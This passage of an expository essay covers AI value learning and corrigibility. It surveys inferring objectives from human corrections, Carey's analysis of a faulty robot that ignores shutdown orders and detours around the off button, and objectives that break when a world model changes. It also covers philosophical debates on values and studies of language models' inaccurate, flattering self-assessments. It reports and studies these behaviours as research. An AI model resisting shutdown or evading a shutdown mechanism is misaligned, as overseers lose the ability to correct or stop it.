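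P(u | θ, β) ∝ exp(−β × C_θ(u))

Here u is the person's action, θ is a candidate objective, and C_θ(u) is the cost of the action under that candidate. If β is high, the person nearly always picks low-cost actions. If β is 0, the person's actions look random under every candidate.

For example, suppose the person can push left, right or down. One candidate objective gives pushing left a cost of 0 and the other pushes a cost of 2. A second does the same for pushing right, so pushing down has a cost of 2 under both. With β = 2, the probability of a downward push is about 0.018 under either candidate, compared with 1/3 if β = 0. If the robot starts out 90 per cent confident that β is 2 and 10 per cent confident that it is 0, it will be 68 per cent confident that β is 0 after one downward push and 98 per cent after two. It should then stop treating the pushes as good evidence for either candidate.

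A missing objective is harder to detect when the robot's list is richer. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with many candidates can usually find one that explains a single push tolerably well, and will mistake a missing objective for slight clumsiness by the person. It may need many varied corrections to detect that no single candidate explains them all. Even then, this shows only that the list is wrong, and the robot has to find the missing objective some other way.

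### Assistants with mistakes in their programming

In the off-switch game, a robot defers because a person's order is evidence about its objective. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how a programming error can remove the incentive to defer. The robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ. Only the person knows θ, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50. In 10 per cent of cases, the programmers have got a sign wrong and the robot calculates 2 + 52θ instead.

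The faulty robot thinks the risky action is worth either 2 or 54. Both are more than 1, so nothing the person could reveal about θ would change its choice, and it ignores an order to shut down. The loss of 50 in 5 per cent of cases lowers the game's expected value by 2.5. No outcome is worth more than 2, so the expected value is negative whatever the person does.

Carey's worked games use a wrong formula for the reward, but Carey notes that a wrong prior can cause the same problem. If the formula is correct but the robot gives θ = 1 a probability of zero, the robot is certain that the risky action is worth 2 and must attribute any objection to human error. The dispute over fully updated deference is about this kind of error in the prior.

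If the programmers hard-code the robot to obey shutdown orders, the person can order the safe action and shut the robot down if it disobeys. This has an expected value of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. But a faulty robot that can reach its goal without passing the button will take that route. Compensating the robot for being shut down, as Armstrong proposed, prevents the detour if the detour would leave the robot slightly worse off, but not if it would leave the robot slightly better off. Carey would prefer a small shutdown module that engineers can verify separately and that the robot has no incentive to remove, even if the rest of its program is wrong. Carey thinks such a system is feasible but doesn't construct one.

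Testing the robot first doesn't fully solve the problem either. Under one proposal, the robot follows orders for a trial period, then acts independently only if its model predicted those orders accurately. Carey imagines a robot that records a good action and a bad one as the same action. It predicts the person's orders perfectly, passes the test, and performs the bad action from then on.

### Objectives written for an old model of the world

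An agent can also lose every objective on its list at once if it defined them all in terms of a model of the world that it later abandons. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents’ Value Systems*, Peter de Blanc imagines a machine whose goal is to keep a region at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms. If the machine replaces classical physics with a quantum theory in which atoms are not basic objects, its utility function may no longer apply to anything in its model.

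One way to avoid this is to define the goal by the agent's own inputs, such as a reward signal, because these don't change when its theory does. De Blanc rejects this, as Dewey did, because the signal is only a proxy for what the designers care about. Instead, he translates the old utility function into the new model:

U′(y) = Σₓ φ(x | y) × U(x)

Here y is a state in the new model, x is a state in the old one, and φ(x | y) is the probability that the translation maps y to x. To find φ, de Blanc also looks for a translation from the old model to the new one, and chooses the pair that best lets each model reproduce the other's predictions. Ideally, you could translate a new state into the old model, predict the effect of an action there, translate the result back, and get nearly the same prediction as the new model makes directly. The two models should also agree about what the agent will observe.

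De Blanc tested the method on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then discovers that the corridor has five squares. In the best of ten runs, the program matched each end of the new corridor with the same end of the old one, the new second square with the old second, and the new fourth with the old third. It split the new middle square almost evenly between the old second and third. The agent should therefore still go to the right-hand end, as most people would expect. If its goal had been to stand on the old third square, the new fourth square would be worth 1 and the middle one about 0.5.

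De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc. It works only for models with a finite number of states, takes too much computation for large ones, and doesn't yet handle a change of sensors. More fundamentally, it matches states by how they behave, and an objective may depend on a distinction the old model couldn't express. Suppose an agent meant to maximize hours of happiness learns about relativity. A traveller at 87 per cent of the speed of light experiences about one hour for every two at home. If hours measured at home count, the agent should put happy people on fast ships, where their happiness lasts twice as long. If the travellers' own hours before some date count, it should keep everybody still. The two measures were the same in the old physics, so the original goal doesn't determine which to use.

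This problem affects abstract reasoning less. For example, a ship's captain can know that the crew will need drinking water even if the chart is wrong. But having water doesn't help the captain decide how to carry out an order to occupy "the island" when the new chart shows two.

### Discovering values or changing them

More facts about the sea might settle which island the admiralty meant. But if nobody at the admiralty had an intention that distinguished between the islands, the order does not determine which one was meant. People's own values may often be like this, and there is lively disagreement about whether people discover their values or make them up as they go.

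The agent-foundations researchers John Wentworth and David Lorell argue that people reason about their values much as they reason about facts, using felt reward as evidence. In their example, a diner tries escamoles and enjoys them, which is evidence that they are worth eating. The diner then learns that they are ant larvae and feels disgusted, which is evidence that they are not. On reflection, the diner decides that the disgust comes from an automatic aversion to insects and gives it less weight.

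Probability theorists call this explaining away. Suppose the diner starts with a credence of 0.3 that eating larvae conflicts with their values, and an independent credence of 0.5 that they have an automatic aversion to insects. Suppose also that either would cause disgust and nothing else would. The probability of disgust is then 1 − 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65, so feeling it raises the diner's credence in a conflict with their values to 0.3/0.65, or about 0.46. If the diner then becomes certain that they have the automatic aversion, that credence returns to 0.3.

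Wentworth and Lorell support this by pointing to how people talk. Someone may say they thought they wanted a certain career, but it was really what their family expected. Critics point out that people also say they used to love something and no longer do, which describes a change rather than an earlier mistake. On this view, a teenager's values change when they grow out of an ambition, and the new values weren't there all along. One critic adds that a person who tries something and finds it disappointing has learned about the thing, not about their values.

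Wentworth and Lorell don't insist that there are real values for these beliefs to match. They compare values to a computer-generated apple on a television screen. There is no apple, but a viewer can still predict what it will look like next, and will blame the television if half the screen turns blue. Another critic replies that if there is no apple, no fact determines whether the blue was a fault or part of the picture. Two people could know everything about someone's feelings and still disagree about whether a pleasure expresses that person's values or hijacks them.

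Wentworth answers that useful quantities often have this feature. Even if you knew the speed of every particle in a gas, a statistical model would leave a little uncertainty about its temperature. So a value can be meaningful without being exactly determined. But the uncertainty about temperature is tiny, while people differ greatly over whether they would want to spend their lives in a machine that gave them perfect experiences.

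The distinction matters to an agent choosing what to do because Good's theorem is about learning facts that already hold. A rough test is whether the order of the agent's experiences affects the preferences it ends up with. Someone who would reach the same opinion of medicine and banking whichever they tried first can treat a trial as a way to find out what they prefer. If they would become devoted to whichever they tried first, the trial partly creates the preference, as with the child whose objective depends on which parent it asks.

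tsvibt (2022), in *Do humans derive values from fictitious imputed coherence?*, suggests how people might create values in this way. The hypothesis is that a person looks at their past behaviour, asks what a coherent agent would have been trying to achieve by it, and adopts the answer as a goal. A captain with a blank order sheet who has drifted north for a week might conclude that his mission is in the north, and begin to pursue it in earnest.

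This would fit the finding that people are more likely to put a large, ugly sign in their garden after agreeing to a small one with a similar message. But people also sometimes treat a good deed as permission to do a bad one. tsvibt admits that other explanations fit most of the examples, and that the hypothesis doesn't specify how people choose among the many goals their behaviour could have served. For example, an infant that stares at snakes could later conclude that they are dangerous or good to eat.

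### When reflection has no single answer

Many people who accept that their present values are muddled hope that ideal reflection would sort them out. On this view, what is valuable for you is whatever an idealized version of you would value, much as in Christiano's definitions. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has defended this view but argues that it may not give a unique answer, because somebody has to specify the idealization.

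Giving the idealized person full information is less neutral than it seems. A being that knew everything would be so unlike you that it is unclear why you should follow its preferences, and what it wants might depend on the order in which it learned the facts. Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods but turns altruists into egoists. You might call that brainwashing before reading it, but afterwards you would call it insight, and information alone doesn't show which description is right.

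You could instead use the kind of reflection you endorse now. But you may be torn about that too, and this approach assumes your present views about reflection can't be mistaken. Or you could use the kind you would endorse after reflecting, but this is circular, like holding a vote to choose a voting system. Many processes would pass that test, since someone brainwashed into loving paperclips may well approve of the brainwashing.

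Carlsmith allows that different kinds of reflection might converge, and that some vagueness would be tolerable even if they didn't. For instance, hardly any of the people you might become would approve of torturing cats, so doing it can still be a mistake. This is a form of the dominance test. Where the possible selves disagree, he thinks you have to decide how much to listen to each, and that this decision partly creates your values. An agent could still average over the selves, but it would have to choose the weights itself, because there is no fact about which self is right for the weights to estimate.

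Some people argue that one should bet on convergence anyway. If reflection converges, you lose by ignoring it, and if it doesn't, no outcome is better than any other, so you lose nothing by deferring to it. This resembles Yudkowsky's early argument that an AI could ignore the possibility that nothing matters, and it has the same weakness. Someone who already cares about their family loses something by deferring to an arbitrary process that leads to different values. The bet is more attractive to people whose convictions are still weak.

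Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks people can't yet say exactly what they value, but don't need to in order to act. Evolution produced human desires through a long series of accidents, so he doesn't expect them to have a short description. But people have plenty of evidence that they prefer joy to sadness, and they can work against disease or human extinction without knowing what the best future would be like. This combines some evidence about what people value with the abstract reasoning that survival keeps open nearly everything they might turn out to want. It is most useful when the world has obvious faults to correct, and less useful for choosing between two good things, such as a longer life and a more adventurous one.

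### Experiences that change what you want

Some choices change the person who makes them. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul asks you to imagine being offered the chance to become a vampire. All your friends who have accepted say it is wonderful, but they are vampires now, and you can't know what it is like until you are one. Paul thinks having a first child is similar, because it teaches parents something they couldn't have learned otherwise and can change what they care about most.

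Standard decision theory needs a utility for each outcome. Paul argues that before you have the experience, you can't assign one by imagining what the outcome would be like for you. You could ask other parents, but they would describe parenthood as it looks to people it has already changed. Even if you could predict your later feelings perfectly, you would still have to decide whether your present or later preferences should count.

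Suppose Alice now rates having a child at 40 and remaining childless at 60. She expects to rate parenthood at 90 if she becomes a parent, and childlessness at 70 if she doesn't. She should remain childless by her present values, but have the child by the values she will hold after each choice. If she gives her later self a weight of w and her present self a weight of 1 − w, having the child is worth 40 + 50w and remaining childless is worth 60 + 10w. She should have the child if w is more than 0.5, but neither self is in a position to set w for both. The calculation also assumes that the two selves' ratings are on a common scale.

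London and Mohseni's theorem about refining one's values doesn't help Alice, because it requires her expected later rating of an action to equal her present one, and she rates the action 40 now but expects to rate it 90 later. She also can't simply trust the later rating, since a drug could produce an even higher one.

Paul suggests that a person can choose such an experience to discover what it is like and who they will become. That makes sense for someone who values discovery in itself, but this is a further preference that Alice may not have. A captain who wants only to carry out the admiralty's orders does not have it, and he has a reason to avoid experiences that would make him stop caring about the envelope, however much he would enjoy them afterwards.

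### AI systems that may not know their own goals

Some recent writers on AI safety think that an AI could be wrong about its own goals. Training might give a system dispositions that appear only in situations it has never met, so that it sincerely expects to behave well and then doesn't. Its overseers might predict this before the system could. One writer multiplies rough estimates of 25, 30 and 60 per cent for three conditions, and guesses that about 4.5 per cent of misaligned near-future systems would be in this position. Others expect that systems trained to reason through long tasks will eventually reason about why they follow instructions, and may then reinterpret their goals.

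A system that suspected it had an unknown long-term goal would also have the reasons described earlier for keeping its options open, and could act on them before learning what the goal was. These arguments are about what might happen. Experiments so far have mostly tested the narrower question of whether language models can describe their own behaviour.

There is evidence that language models can sometimes report accurately on themselves. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) describes earlier work in which Betley and colleagues trained models to behave in certain ways, such as taking risks, without training them to describe this behavior. The models could describe it anyway. Researchers have also altered a model's internal states directly and checked whether its self-reports change to match. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*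 (2026) uses this method and finds limited introspection, though it is unclear how far the result carries over to natural conditions.

Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, trained three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on either wrong answers to trivia questions or insecure code. Both kinds of training made the models more harmful in general. The researchers then retrained them on correct answers or secure code. At each stage, they scored the models' most harmful answers to provocative questions and asked the models to rate themselves. Scores in the table run from 0 to 1, and higher is worse.

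| Stage | Trivia models: harmfulness | Trivia models: own rating | Code models: harmfulness | Code models: own rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| After harmful training | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| After retraining | 0.43 | 0.14 | 0.24 | 0.23 |

The models' ratings of themselves rise and fall with their behaviour, but the retrained trivia models rated themselves as nearly harmless when they had recovered only about halfway. A model trained to give wrong answers might also call itself harmful because that was the wrong answer before the training. This can't easily explain the code models, whose ratings changed in the same direction without any training on false answers.

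Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, set a harder test and got a much more negative result. Across the different situations in nine evaluations, they measured how often models behaved in certain ways, such as giving up a correct answer when a user objected. They then asked each model to predict its own rates. The twelve entries included Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, each with and without extra reasoning.

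The models' predictions of their own behavior had almost no correlation with what they did (0.04 on average) when they saw only a description of each situation. Showing them the exact test questions raised this to 0.24. The same models' answers about "capable AI agents in general" predicted their behavior about as well, at 0.28, and the average of other models' predictions about themselves did better, at 0.35. Asking a model about itself mainly made the answers more flattering, and the largest models showed no clear improvement in self-knowledge.

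The two studies are compatible, because a model could tell that training had made it worse overall without knowing in which situations it would misbehave. Knowing the situations matters more to someone deciding where it is safe to use the model. Neither study tests whether a model has an ultimate objective or knows what it is. A model could predict its own behaviour correctly and still be wrong about the objective behind it.

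Blandfort and Pawar also tried to teach four models about themselves by training them on records of their own behaviour. The models got better at predicting the kind of behaviour in the records, but the training also changed that behaviour, so their new self-descriptions partly matched how they had behaved before the training.
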